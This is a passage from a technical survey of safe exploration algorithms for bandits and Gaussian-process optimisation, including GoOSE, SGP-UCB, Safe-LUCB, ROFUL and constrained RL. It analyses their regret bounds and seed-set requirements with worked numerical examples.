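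### Expanding only when the payoff requires it

Losalka and Scarlett call expansion "purely explorative" and point out that exploring the constraint before optimising may already incur high regret during the exploration. GoOSE ("goal-oriented safe exploration") is the natural test of how much of this exploration a learner can avoid. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause designed it in 2019, in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, to be added to any optimisation algorithm that ignores safety.

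GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set, which contains the certified actions, and an optimistic set, which contains every action the learner might still be able to certify at accuracy $\epsilon$, given the upper bounds on $g$. An unconstrained algorithm, such as GP-UCB, proposes an action from the optimistic set. If that action is certified, the learner takes it and observes the payoff.

Otherwise, GoOSE looks for certified actions whose readings could help certify the proposal, or an intermediate action on the way to it. It samples the one with the widest interval for $g$ and repeats this until it has certified the proposal or ruled it out. If GoOSE rules the proposal out, it removes that action from the optimistic set and obtains a new proposal.

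With GP-UCB, this restores the step in the regret proof that fails under a constraint. As long as the confidence intervals hold, the best action reachable at accuracy $\epsilon$ stays in the optimistic set, so the action $x_t$ that GP-UCB proposes has an upper bound on its payoff at least as high as that of the best reachable action. If $x_t$ is certified, the usual regret bound applies to that round.

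The other rounds can still give low rewards, but Turchetta and colleagues prove that the number of constraint readings is at most about $C_1|\bar R_0(S_0)|\beta\gamma/\epsilon^2$. The regret bound is therefore similar to StageOpt's, with a constant for expansion added to the regret of GP-UCB, measured against the reachable benchmark. In the worst case, GoOSE does no better than exploring everything first. It saves exploration when GP-UCB stops proposing points in an uncertain region before GoOSE has explored it.

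In experiments with random functions, GoOSE had lower average regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt. Turchetta and colleagues used 40 functions of one variable and 10 of two, and counted both payoff and constraint readings as rounds. The advantage was larger in two dimensions, where more of the boundary is irrelevant to the optimum. They also simulated a rover that had to find a safe path across Martian terrain. GoOSE found its first path with 30% as many samples as an earlier method that explored without a goal.

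In the experiments with random functions, however, payoff and constraint were the same function. This favours GoOSE, because every reading near the safety limit also shows that the payoff there is low, so GP-UCB soon proposes actions elsewhere. If the two functions are unrelated, readings of $g$ give no information about $f$. Far beyond the certified set, the GP for $f$ still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so with a multiplier of 3 the upper bound on the payoff is close to 3. Unless a certified action has a payoff about three prior standard deviations above the mean, GP-UCB keeps proposing actions in that region. GoOSE must then certify them or rule them out one after another, and may explore much of the boundary after all.

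## Exploring first, then optimising: the first sub-linear regret bound

The theorems for StageOpt and GoOSE do not bound cumulative regret, and their benchmark is only the best action reachable from the seed set. In 2020 Amani and colleagues bounded cumulative regret against a more demanding benchmark, the best action that clears the threshold by a margin $\epsilon$, wherever it lies. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, samples the seed actions until it can predict the constraint function $g$ well enough everywhere, rather than expanding the certified set one neighbour at a time.

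The action set is finite, and the reward $f$ and safety function $g$ are drawn from GPs with known kernels. For the first $T'$ rounds, the learner picks seed actions uniformly at random and records readings of both $f$ and $g$. It then follows the GP-UCB rule within the certified safe set $S_t$, which contains the actions whose lower confidence bound on $g$ is at least $h$. The seeds are safe by assumption and every later action comes from $S_t$, so the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

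The second phase needs the GP-UCB rule because a learner that always samples the most uncertain action never settles on a good one. Amani and colleagues give the example of a linear payoff and a safe set that contains a unit vector along each axis. The most uncertain direction always has the fewest readings, so the learner cycles through the axes forever and its regret grows linearly.

### Certifying the benchmark action

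Let $x^*$ be the best action with $g(x^*) \ge h + \epsilon$. The regret proof for GP-UCB applies in every round where $x^* \in S_t$. The first phase must therefore be long enough for the learner to certify $x^*$ as safe in all later rounds.

When the confidence intervals hold, the posterior mean at $x^*$ is at least $g(x^*) - \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{g,t-1}(x^*)$, where $\sigma_{g,t-1}$ is the posterior standard deviation of $g$. The learner subtracts the same amount again for caution, so its lower bound at $x^*$ is at least

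$$g(x^*) - 2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{g,t-1}(x^*) \ge h + \epsilon - 2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{g,t-1}(x^*).$$

This is at least $h$ whenever

$$\sigma_{g,t-1}^2(x^*) \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{4\beta_t}.$$

The learner does not know which action is $x^*$, so it has to bring the variance of $g$ below this level at every action that might be $x^*$, using readings at the seeds alone.

To see when that is possible, write the kernel of $g$ as an inner product of feature vectors, $k(x,x') = \varphi(x)^{\top}\varphi(x')$. For a linear kernel the features are the coordinates of $x$, and for a polynomial kernel they are products of coordinates. If $\Phi$ is the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the past actions, the posterior variance is

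$$\sigma_{g,t}^2(x) = \sigma^2 \varphi(x)^{\top}\bigl(\Phi^{\top}\Phi + \sigma^2 I\bigr)^{-1}\varphi(x).$$

The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ adds up the evidence in each direction of feature space, and its smallest eigenvalue is the amount of evidence in the direction the learner knows least about. Because feature vectors have length at most 1, the variance at any action is at most $\sigma^2$ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of $\Phi^{\top}\Phi + \sigma^2 I$.

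Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\varphi(x)\varphi(x)^{\top}$ over the seed set. After $T'$ random rounds, we would expect at least $\lambda T'$ units of evidence in every direction. Because the actions are independent, a standard inequality for random matrices guarantees half of that with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $T' \ge (8/\lambda)\log(d_g/\delta)$, where $d_g$ is the number of features. From then on,

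$$\sigma_{g,t-1}^2(x^*) \le \frac{2\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2 + \lambda T'}.$$

Later readings can only lower the variance. Comparing this bound with $\epsilon^2/(4\beta_T)$ gives the length of the first phase:

$$T' = \max\left\{\frac{8\sigma^2\beta_T}{\lambda\epsilon^2},\; \frac{8}{\lambda}\log\frac{d_g}{\delta}\right\}.$$

The regret bound follows by adding the two phases. Let $B$ be a number such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no two actions differ in payoff by more than $B$. (This $B$ is a bound on the range of payoffs and has nothing to do with the RKHS norm bound of the same name.) Each round of exploration costs at most $B$, and the second phase costs no more than GP-UCB does without a constraint. If $T \ge T'$, then with probability at least $1-3\delta$,

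$$R_T \le B\,T' + \sqrt{C_1 T \beta_T \gamma_T}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

The failure probability is $3\delta$ because the confidence intervals, the evidence from the random phase and the payoff range can each fail with probability $\delta$. For fixed $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$, $T'$ grows only like $\log T$, so regret is sub-linear whenever GP-UCB's bound is. The kernel of $f$ matters only through $\gamma_T$, and the requirements on the seed set depend only on $g$.

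### What the seed set must contain

The bound is useful only if $\lambda$ is positive, which requires the seeds' feature vectors to span the feature space. The learner can check this before it starts, because $\lambda$ depends only on the kernel and the seed set.

Suppose tolerance, measured relative to an untreated patient, is linear in the doses of two drugs, where a full dose of either drug is 1. The last column uses $\sigma = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta_T = 50$.

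| Two seed actions | $\lambda$ | Exploration rounds $T'$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1): a full dose of each drug alone | 0.5 | 800 |
| (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2): a fifth of a dose of each alone | 0.02 | 20,000 |
| (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.17): almost the same mixture | 0.0076 | 53,000 |
| (1, 0) and (0.5, 0): two doses of the first drug | 0 | no finite number |

The learner finds out nothing about the second drug from two doses of the first. Very low doses provide information about both drugs, but their effects are so small that noise hides them.

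A spanning seed set needs at least as many actions as the kernel has features. A linear kernel in $d$ dimensions has $d$ features, and a polynomial kernel of degree $p$ has $\binom{d+p}{d}$.

The squared exponential kernel has infinitely many features, which no finite seed set can span. For the analysis only, Amani and colleagues replace it with an approximation that has $D$ features and an error of at most $\epsilon_0$ for every pair of actions. This adds up to $4t^3\epsilon_0/\sigma^2$ to the variance bound in round $t$. They require

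$$\epsilon_0 \le \frac{\epsilon^2\sigma^2}{32\,T^3\beta_T},$$

which uses up half of the permitted variance. The first term of $T'$ then doubles to $16\sigma^2\beta_T/(\tilde\lambda\epsilon^2)$, where $\tilde\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue for the approximate features.

With sine and cosine waves at well-chosen frequencies as features, the error shrinks exponentially as their number grows, and a number of order $(d + \log(T/\epsilon))^d$ is enough. The seed set must contain at least that many actions with independent feature vectors. For $T = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring the constant in the last column, the minimum sizes are:

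| Dimension $d$ | Linear kernel | Polynomial kernel of degree 2 | Squared exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 180 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 3,100 |
| 6 | 6 | 28 | 29 million |

In a later conference version of the paper, Amani and colleagues reduce this requirement for constraints that are sums of simpler functions, each depending on its own small group of variables. The requirement then depends on the number of variables in the largest group instead of on $d$. If six variables split into groups of one, two and three, the requirement falls from the last row of the table to the row for $d = 3$. In a simulation with these groups over 1,000 rounds, the algorithm had lower regret when it used the additive structure than when it did not.

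### Extrapolating in one step

Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, object that the assumptions on the seed set depend strongly on the kernel. They think the idea suits mainly finite-dimensional feature spaces, such as those of linear and polynomial kernels. In their 2024 paper, they attribute the limitation to the "one-shot" expansion of the safe set and say that extremely smooth kernels may also be suitable.

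One-shot expansion can be expensive even with few features. Suppose tolerance is a polynomial function of the dose and the seeds are 1, 2, 3 and 4 mg. The doctor gives each seed dose to the same number of patients, fits the polynomial by least squares and predicts tolerance at 8 mg. To be as accurate as a single reading at 8 mg, she needs this many patients:

| Assumed shape of $g$ | Patients at 1 to 4 mg |
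|---|---|
| Straight line | 25 |
| Quadratic | 870 |
| Cubic | 54,000 |

The four seeds span the feature space in each case, so the theorem applies, but $\lambda$ is very small for the cubic. A doctor who expanded the safe set step by step would take readings at 5, 6 and 7 mg on the way, and would never have to predict so far ahead.

For rough functions, adding more patients eventually stops helping. In the earlier Matérn example, knowing $g$ exactly from 1 to 4 mg still left a standard deviation of 0.80 at 5 mg. With $\beta_t = 45.7$, the variance condition holds at 5 mg only if $\epsilon$ is at least 10.8 prior standard deviations, a margin that a draw from the GP will practically never have. Amani and colleagues also mention an approximation that uses waves with random frequencies and covers many other kernels. The number of features it needs grows like $1/\epsilon_0^2$, and $\epsilon_0$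 has to shrink like $1/T^3$, so the seed set would need about $T^6$ actions.

The proof also has a problem with the squared exponential kernel, because $\tilde\lambda$ shrinks as $T$ grows. A longer run needs a more accurate approximation and therefore more features, which add very little to the kernel. The eigenvalues of the approximate kernel differ from those of the exact one by at most $\epsilon_0$, and for the number of wave features the proof uses, the corresponding exact eigenvalue is already far below $\epsilon_0$. So $\tilde\lambda$ is at most about $\epsilon_0$, which is of order $1/T^3$. The formula for $T'$ therefore grows at least like $T^3$, and long runs cannot meet the condition $T \ge T'$.

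By this reasoning, the theorem establishes sub-linear regret for constraints with finitely many features but not for the squared exponential kernel. The algorithm may still achieve sub-linear regret with that kernel. The values of $g$ on an interval then determine the whole function, so a more direct analysis might give a useful $T'$.

Amani and colleagues concede that their assumptions on the seed set may look restrictive next to SafeOpt's, which can start from a single action. They reply that this freedom has drawbacks, since SafeOpt and StageOpt both need a known Lipschitz constant and neither can find $x^*$ in a safe region separate from the seeds. SGP-UCB can reach such a region because it does not need a chain of certified neighbours.

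For a linear constraint this seems a good trade, because a few independent seeds remove the need for gradual expansion. For a smooth function of several variables, the learner would need to start with thousands of actions already known to be safe, so much of the safety problem would have to be solved in advance.

### The theorem and the experiment

Amani and colleagues tested SGP-UCB on 100 actions drawn at random from the unit disc, with squared exponential kernels for $f$ and $g$. They set $T = 500$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which gives $\beta_T = 45.7$. The first term in the formula for $T'$ is then

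$$\frac{16 \times 0.01 \times 45.7}{\tilde\lambda \times 0.0001} \approx \frac{73{,}000}{\tilde\lambda}.$$

Since the feature vectors have length 1, the $D$ eigenvalues add up to 1, and $\tilde\lambda$ is at most $1/D$. Even the impossible value $\tilde\lambda = 1$ would require 73,000 rounds of exploration, while the run has only 500 rounds. With 25 features, as many as the largest seed set could span, exploration would take at least 1.8 million rounds. The required accuracy $\epsilon_0$ is also extreme, at about $5 \times 10^{-18}$. Under the paper's error bound, reaching this accuracy on the unit square with a length-scale of 1 takes at least 196 features, almost twice the number of actions in the experiment.

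In practice, Amani and colleagues ended exploration once the certified set had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at the latest, instead of using the formula. They acknowledge that all existing guarantees for safe GP optimisation have loose constants, so the algorithms are hard to compare and researchers have to tune parameters such as $T'$ by hand.

Loose constants explain only part of the 73,000, however. Even if the learner could take readings at $x^*$ itself, it would need about $4\beta_T\sigma^2/\epsilon^2 \approx 18{,}300$ of them to meet the variance condition. The proof multiplies this by four, with one factor of two for the randomness of exploration and another for the approximate kernel. Replacing the multiplier $\sqrt{\beta_T} = 6.8$ by 2 would reduce the 18,300 readings to 1,600, which is still more than three times the whole run. So many readings are needed mainly because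 the margin is only a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise.

The theorem must hold even when the benchmark action clears the threshold by only 0.01. In a random problem, the best action often clears it by much more. If the true margin is 0.5, about seven readings at $x^*$ would be enough to certify that action, so a cap of 100 rounds can work well even though the theorem does not cover that cap.

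The payoff bound $B$ is much looser. The paper's general formula sets it to $2\sqrt{2\log(2|D|)}/\delta$ prior standard deviations, where $|D|$ is the number of actions. For 100 actions and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 651 standard deviations. The proof derives the formula from Markov's inequality, which uses only the average size of the largest payoff. A union bound over the 100 normally distributed payoffs gives 8.6, and using this value instead would lower the first term of the regret bound by a factor of about 75.

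Amani and colleagues compared four safe algorithms starting from the same seed sets: SGP-UCB, StageOpt, SafeOpt-MC and a version of SGP-UCB without the first phase. They used GP-UCB with full knowledge of the safe set as a reference. They averaged the regret over 30 random problems, and the results depended on the number of seeds.

With 1 to 10 seeds, SGP-UCB did poorly because the seeds gave too little information about $g$ elsewhere. With 11 to 20 seeds, StageOpt did well by comparison. With 21 to 25, SGP-UCB had lower regret than both StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC, whose reachable sets did not include $x^*$. The version without exploration had almost linear regret in every case because it never expanded the certified set properly.

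SGP-UCB therefore outperformed the other algorithms only when the learner already knew that more than a fifth of all actions were safe. The comparison may also have disadvantaged StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC, because Amani and colleagues used the Lipschitz constant to certify actions for them, as the theorems for those algorithms require. They note that the inventors of both methods used the GP alone in their own experiments.

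### The price of removing the margin

With a fixed margin $\epsilon$, SGP-UCB's regret against the best truly safe action can still be linear. If $T$ is known in advance, the learner can use a smaller $\epsilon$ for a longer run, but then it has to explore for longer.

Suppose the margin costs payoff in proportion to its size, so that the best action with margin $\epsilon$ pays at most $c\,\epsilon$ less than the best truly safe action. Suppose also that $g$ has finitely many features, so that $\lambda$ does not depend on $\epsilon$. Exploration then costs $K/\epsilon^2$, where $K = 8B\sigma^2\beta_T/\lambda$. Apart from GP-UCB's own regret, the total is at most

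$$c\,\epsilon\,T + \frac{K}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ to zero gives

$$\epsilon = \left(\frac{2K}{cT}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{with a total of} \quad \frac{3}{2}\,(2K)^{1/3}(cT)^{2/3}.$$

The best margin shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$ and regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, provided $\gamma_T$ is small enough that GP-UCB's regret does not dominate. With $c = K = 1$ (ignoring the slow growth of $K$), the total is 189 after 1,000 rounds and 18,900 after a million, so the average regret per round is a tenth as large in the longer run. If the margin were $\epsilon = 1/\sqrt{T}$ instead, exploration would take a constant fraction of the run and regret would be linear.

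The assumption that the loss in payoff is proportional to the margin $\epsilon$ fails if the payoff jumps at the safety limit or if $g$ is almost flat near it. With a finite list of actions, the loss is usually not proportional to the margin. In the ten-dose trial, the best safe dose of 9 mg has a tolerance of 52, so any $\epsilon$ up to 2 points leaves it in the benchmark, and removing the margin adds no regret. If its tolerance were exactly 50, any positive margin would exclude it.

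### Safe-LUCB and the safety gap

Amani and colleagues prove the same two rates in their 2019 paper on linear bandits. In the notation used here, the payoff is $f(x) = \theta^{\top}x$ and the constraint is $g(x) = \theta^{\top}Mx \ge -c$, where the matrix $M$ and the constant $c > 0$ are known and the vector $\theta$ is unknown. Actions form a convex set with the origin in its interior. The learner sees only noisy payoffs, but it can also use them to learn about $g$ because both functions depend on the same $\theta$.

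Safe-LUCB derives its own seed set from a known upper bound $S$ on the length of $\theta$, which implies that every action with $\|Mx\| \le c/S$ must be safe. These actions surround the origin and span every direction, which makes $\lambda$ positive. Safe-LUCB samples them at random for $T'$ rounds and then follows an upper confidence rule inside the certified set.

Let $x^*$ now be the best truly safe action. If it lies exactly on the limit, the learner may never certify it, but it can certify a scaled-down version. Let $w$ be the most by which the learner's lower bound on $g(x^*)$ can fall short of the true value. Everything is linear, so the lower bound at $\alpha x^*$ is at least $\alpha(g(x^*) - w)$. Since $g(x^*) \ge -c$, the learner can certify $\alpha x^*$ when

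$$\alpha = \frac{c}{c+w}.$$

Payoffs lie between $-1$ and 1, so scaling down reduces the payoff by at most $1 - \alpha \le w/c$ per round. If $w$ is a tenth of $c$, the loss is at most 0.1 per round.

After $T'$ rounds of exploration, $w$ is of order $1/\sqrt{\lambda T'}$, up to logarithmic factors. The extra loss in the second phase is then of order $T/(c\sqrt{\lambda T'})$, while exploration adds at most $2T'$ to the regret. Choosing $T'$ of order $T^{2/3}$ balances the two and gives regret of the same order. The proof needs no separate assumption about how much reward is lost by keeping a safety margin, because convexity and linearity guarantee that a slightly safer action exists and that its reward is only slightly lower.

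The rate improves if $x^*$ satisfies the safety constraint with a known gap $\Delta > 0$. Up to logarithmic factors, an exploration phase of order $1/(\lambda\Delta^2)$ is then enough to certify that $x^*$ is safe, and regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$. Lower bounds for linear bandits without constraints rule out a better power of $T$. The advantage disappears when $\Delta$ is smaller than about $T^{-1/3}$, because exploration alone then takes more than $T^{2/3}$ rounds.

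A two-dimensional simulation shows that the exploration phase matters even when the best action is far inside the safety limit. Safe-LUCB explored for the first 1,054 of 100,000 rounds and could certify the best action as safe as soon as the second phase began. A version without the exploration phase had not certified it after 50,000 rounds, and its regret was much higher.

If the learner doesn't know the gap $\Delta$, Amani and colleagues suggest GSLUCB, a variant that computes a lower confidence bound on the gap during exploration. It stops exploring after the number of rounds that bound requires, or when the $T^{2/3}$ schedule ends, whichever comes first. In simulations with 15 actions in four dimensions, averaged over 20 problems, its regret came close to that of Safe-LUCB with a known gap. They do not prove a better rate for GSLUCB, and the bound on the gap is difficult to compute when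 there are infinitely many actions. They leave open whether any algorithm can improve on $T^{2/3}$ when the best action lies exactly on the limit.

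## Linear and monotone constraints: learning the limit while earning payoff

SGP-UCB and Safe-LUCB start with a phase of pure exploration, and every round of it adds to their regret. Some constraints make a separate phase unnecessary. Suppose the learner knows a path from a safe action towards the best one, and knows that actions along it are safe up to some limit. It can then play the furthest action on the path that it can certify as safe. This action falls well short of the limit only when the learner is still unsure about $g$ there, so playing it provides a measurement where one is needed.

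Regret is sub-linear if the loss in each round is at most a constant times the width of the confidence interval at the action played, because the GP-UCB proof bounds the sum of these widths whichever actions the learner takes. With a linear constraint, the learner approaches the limit along a straight line from a known safe action. With a monotone constraint, it gradually increases one variable, such as the dose of a drug.

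### Shrinking the most promising action

Let the payoff be $f(x) = \theta^{\top}x$ and the constraint $g(x) = a^{\top}x \ge -b$. The learner knows $b > 0$ but neither vector. The action $x = 0$ is then safe with a margin of $b$. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, solve this problem with an algorithm called ROFUL. After each action the learner gets a noisy reading of both functions, and it estimates both vectors by regularised least squares. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true values of $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ always lie within

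$$w_t(x) = \beta_t \sqrt{x^{\top} V_t^{-1} x}, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^{\top}$$

of their estimates. The half-width $w_t(x)$ is proportional to the length of $x$, so halving an action halves the uncertainty about it.

In each round, ROFUL finds the actions that might be safe, meaning those whose upper bound on $g$ is at least $-b$, and picks the one with the highest upper bound on payoff, $\tilde{x}_t$. The best safe action $x^*$ is one of the candidates, so this upper bound is at least $f(x^*)$. That inequality can fail when the learner may choose only from the certified set. But $\tilde{x}_t$ may be unsafe, so the learner plays $x_t = \gamma_t \tilde{x}_t$, where $\gamma_t \le 1$ is the largest factor for which it can certify that $x_t$ is safe.

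To see how much it has to shrink the action, note that the lower bound on $g(\tilde{x}_t)$ is $2w_t(\tilde{x}_t)$ below the upper bound, and therefore at least $-b - 2w_t(\tilde{x}_t)$. Multiplying the action by $\gamma$ multiplies this bound by $\gamma$ too, and the result is at least $-b$ if

$$\gamma \le \frac{b}{b + 2w_t(\tilde{x}_t)}.$$

The learner can always use a factor at least this large. Since $w_t(x_t) = \gamma_t w_t(\tilde{x}_t)$, rearranging gives

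$$1 - \gamma_t \le \frac{2w_t(x_t)}{b}.$$

If the margin is 20 tolerance points and the half-width at $\tilde{x}_t$ is 5, the learner can play at least two thirds of the proposed action. When the half-width falls to 0.5, it can play at least 95%. If the margin is only 2 points, a half-width of 0.5 guarantees only two thirds.

The regret of a round has two parts:

$$f(x^*) - f(x_t) = \bigl(f(x^*) - f(\tilde{x}_t)\bigr) + \bigl(f(\tilde{x}_t) - f(x_t)\bigr).$$

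The first part is at most $2w_t(\tilde{x}_t)$, as in the GP-UCB proof. The second is the payoff lost by shrinking the action. If every action has norm at most 1, this loss is at most $(1-\gamma_t)\|\theta\|$, and therefore at most $2\|\theta\|w_t(x_t)/b$.

The first part still refers to the width at $\tilde{x}_t$, which the learner did not play. It equals $2w_t(x_t)/\gamma_t$, so we need to know that $\gamma_t$ is never tiny. The learner knows an upper bound $S_a \ge b$ on the length of $a$, which guarantees that every action of length at most $b/S_a$ is safe. It never has to shrink by a factor smaller than $b/S_a$, and therefore

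$$f(x^*) - f(x_t) \le \frac{2(\|\theta\| + S_a)}{b}\, w_t(x_t).$$

A standard inequality for linear bandits says that the terms $x_t^{\top}V_t^{-1}x_t$ add up to at most $2d\log(1 + T/(\lambda d))$. With the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gives

$$R_T \le \frac{\beta_T\,(S_a + \|\theta\|)}{b}\sqrt{8dT\log\bigl(1 + T/(\lambda d)\bigr)}.$$

Because $\beta_T$ is of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$, regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}/b$, up to logarithmic factors. This dependence on $d$ and $T$ matches the best possible rate for linear bandits without constraints.

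The constants are large, though. In two dimensions, with vectors of length 1 (with tight known bounds), noise with standard deviation 0.1, $b = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound on average regret is 0.72 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.09 after a million. A learner who always played $x = 0$ would lose at most 1 per round.

Safe-LUCB's analysis also scales down the best action, but the algorithm's regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ when that action lies on the limit. The learner sees only payoffs, which measure $\theta^{\top}x$ at action $x$, while the constraint depends on $\theta^{\top}Mx$. Playing the scaled-down action therefore need not narrow the interval that made the scaling necessary.

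### Choosing from the certified set with a larger bonus

*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019) was the first work on linear bandits with a separate unknown linear constraint and noisy readings of the constraint's value. Its algorithm, Safe-LTS, randomly draws a plausible payoff vector and takes the certified action with the highest payoff under that vector. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) introduced OPLB, which maximises an upper confidence bound on payoff instead.

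Unlike ROFUL, neither algorithm proposes an action outside the certified set. They compensate for the missing actions by exaggerating the uncertainty about payoffs. Hutchinson and colleagues analyse a generic version of this method for their own setting. The learner takes the certified action that maximises the estimated payoff plus $\kappa w_t(x)$, with

$$\kappa = 1 + \frac{2S_\theta}{b},$$

where $S_\theta$ is a known upper bound on the length of $\theta$.

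This value works because the learner can certify some scaled-down version $\alpha x^*$ of the best action, with $1-\alpha \le 2w_t(\alpha x^*)/b$. Scaling down loses at most $S_\theta(1-\alpha)$ in payoff, which is no more than the extra bonus of $(2S_\theta/b)\,w_t(\alpha x^*)$. The inflated upper bound at $\alpha x^*$ is therefore at least $f(x^*)$, and the usual proof applies.

| Algorithm | Payoffs the learner sees | What must be safe | Regret, up to logarithms |
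|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LTS | Noisy reading at its own action | Every action | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |
| OPLB | Noisy reading at its own action | The average over the distribution it draws from | $d\sqrt{T}/b$ |
| ROFUL | Noisy reading at its own action | Every action | $d\sqrt{T}/b$ |
| Sridharan and Yoo | Payoffs of all actions | Every action | $d\sqrt{T}/b$ |

For OPLB, $b$ is the margin of a known safe action, which need not be the origin. According to Sridharan and Yoo, Pacchiano and colleagues strengthened the OPLB result in 2024 from safety in expectation to safety with high probability.

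The choice between ROFUL and the generic method depends on what the learner knows. Apart from a common factor, ROFUL's regret bound is $2(\|\theta\| + S_a)/b$ and the generic method's is $2(1 + S_\theta/b)$. Suppose $\theta$ has length 0.5 and the known upper bounds $S_a$ and $S_\theta$ are both 1. ROFUL's value is then lower when $b = 0.8$ (3.75 against 4.5) and higher when $b = 0.2$ (15 against 12). Hutchinson and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with ten random directions and 30 trials per setting. ROFUL had lower average regret when they drew $b$ between 0.25 and 1. When they drew it between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar and the generic method's results varied less.

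Sridharan and Yoo use shrinking to control their complexity measure $V_\kappa$, which compares the payoff lost to safety with the information gained about the constraint. Their seed set contains every action of length at most $b$. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes $\tilde{x}_t$, and the learner plays the largest certified multiple $\gamma_t\tilde{x}_t$. At that action, one plausible constraint function is exactly at the limit while another leaves a margin of at least $(1-\gamma_t)b$, so the two differ by at least that much. Heavy shrinking loses a lot of payoff, but it also makes the reading informative. If payoffs change by at most $L$ per unit of distance and no action is longer than $D$, then $\kappa = LD/b$ makes $V_\kappa$ at most zero in every round.

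This theorem also covers payoffs that change from round to round. The best earlier bound in that setting was of order $T^{2/3}$, from a 2022 algorithm by Chaudhary and Kalathil that explored first.

### Star-shaped action sets and several constraints

The shrinking argument requires only that the action set be star-convex about the origin, meaning that it contains the line segment from the origin to each of its points. The set need not be convex. For example, a set of line segments extending from the origin in different directions is star-convex, even though a point halfway between two segments is not in the set. For a controller, each segment could represent a direction of movement, and the distance from the origin its strength.

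Along any spoke on which the best action could lie, payoff rises with distance, so the best choice is always as far out as safety allows. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore treat the problem as one of choosing directions. They define a gap $\Delta$ between the best payoff and that of any safe action in another direction. If $\Delta > 0$, the number of rounds in which ROFUL picks a wrong direction is at most of order

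$$\frac{d^2\log^2 T}{b^2\Delta^2}.$$

A learner who knows $\Delta$ can run ROFUL until it has played one direction more often than this bound allows for wrong directions. It then only has to learn how far to go in that direction. Its regret is of order $d^2/(b^2\Delta) + \sqrt{T}/b$, up to logarithmic factors. In a long run with ten dimensions, this would be roughly a tenth of the general bound.

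For a finite number $k$ of spokes, they also propose Safe-PE, which works in phases of doubling length. In each phase it plays the actions it is most uncertain about among those certified safe, then discards directions with low estimated payoff and extends the others as far as it can certify safety. A confidence interval at one point on a spoke determines the intervals at all its other points, so the union bound has to cover only $k$ directions. Regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}/b^2$, with $k$ appearing only in logarithms. This improves the dependence on $d$ when $k$ is much smaller than $2^d$, but worsens the dependence on the margin $b$. In a simulation with ten coordinate directions, ROFUL clearly outperformed Safe-PE, even though ROFUL's bound is weaker.

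Both papers extend the argument to several constraints. Hutchinson and colleagues let the learner observe a noisy vector $Ax$ with $n$ components, which must stay inside a known convex set. If that set contains a ball of radius $r$ around the origin, the shrinking factor satisfies

$$\gamma_t \ge 1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}}{r}\,w_t(x_t),$$

so $r/\sqrt{n}$ takes the place of the margin $b$. For $m$ linear constraints with a common limit, Sridharan and Yoo obtain regret of order $md\sqrt{T}/b$, because the eluder dimension grows by a factor of $m$.

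They also cover constraints of the form $\sigma(a^{\top}x + b) \ge 0$, where $\sigma$ is a known, smooth, non-decreasing function with $\sigma(0) = 0$. Here the bound tends to infinity as the smallest slope of $\sigma$ approaches zero, for the same reason as in the earlier example of the flat limit.

### Mixing instead of shrinking

Shrinking an action does not work for a finite list of machine settings, because the scaled-down setting may not be on the list. If the constraint only has to hold on average over the learner's random choice, the learner can instead choose randomly between a promising action and the known safe one, as in the two-world example. Average payoff and average safety are both linear in the probability of choosing the promising action, so changing that probability moves both averages along a straight line, even when there are no actions between the two.

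*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* gives a separate algorithm for a finite set of $K$ actions, with regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ divided by the margin of the known safe action. It also shows that with $m$ constraints some optimal strategy uses at most $m+1$ actions, so with one constraint the learner never needs to mix more than two.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) apply mixing to reinforcement learning in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*. Their learner chooses a policy, a rule for selecting actions in every state, and the policy's expected total safety score must reach the threshold in every episode. They contrast this with a limit on every step, which can be stricter than necessary. For example, a drone may briefly draw a lot of power as long as it doesn't empty its battery.

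Policies may depend on the learner's estimates in complicated ways, so there is no obvious vector to shrink. Kitamura and colleagues instead assume that the learner knows one policy that clears the threshold by a margin $\xi$. In the linear bandit version, which they explain first, the learner plays this safe policy whenever the half-width of the interval for its score exceeds $\xi/2$. Otherwise, the learner chooses the policy with the highest inflated upper bound on payoff among those it can certify as safe.

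The certified set might still exclude the best policy, or even be empty. To rule out an empty set, let $u$ be the half-width for the safe policy and $v$ the one for the best policy. The learner can then certify a mixture that gives the best policy the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{\xi - 2u}{\xi - 2u + 2v}.$$

With $\xi = 0.2$, $u = 0.05$ and $v = 0.1$, this weight is one third. The learner never computes the mixture, since the best policy is unknown. The proof requires only that the mixture exists, because the inflated bonus offsets the payoff lost by mixing.

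The learner has to fall back on the safe policy in only a logarithmic number of rounds, of order $d^2/\xi^2$ up to logarithmic factors. Total regret over $K$ rounds is of order $d^2/\xi^2 + \sqrt{d^3K}/\xi$. Instead of exploring for a fixed phase, the learner uses this fallback only when its uncertainty about the safe policy requires it.

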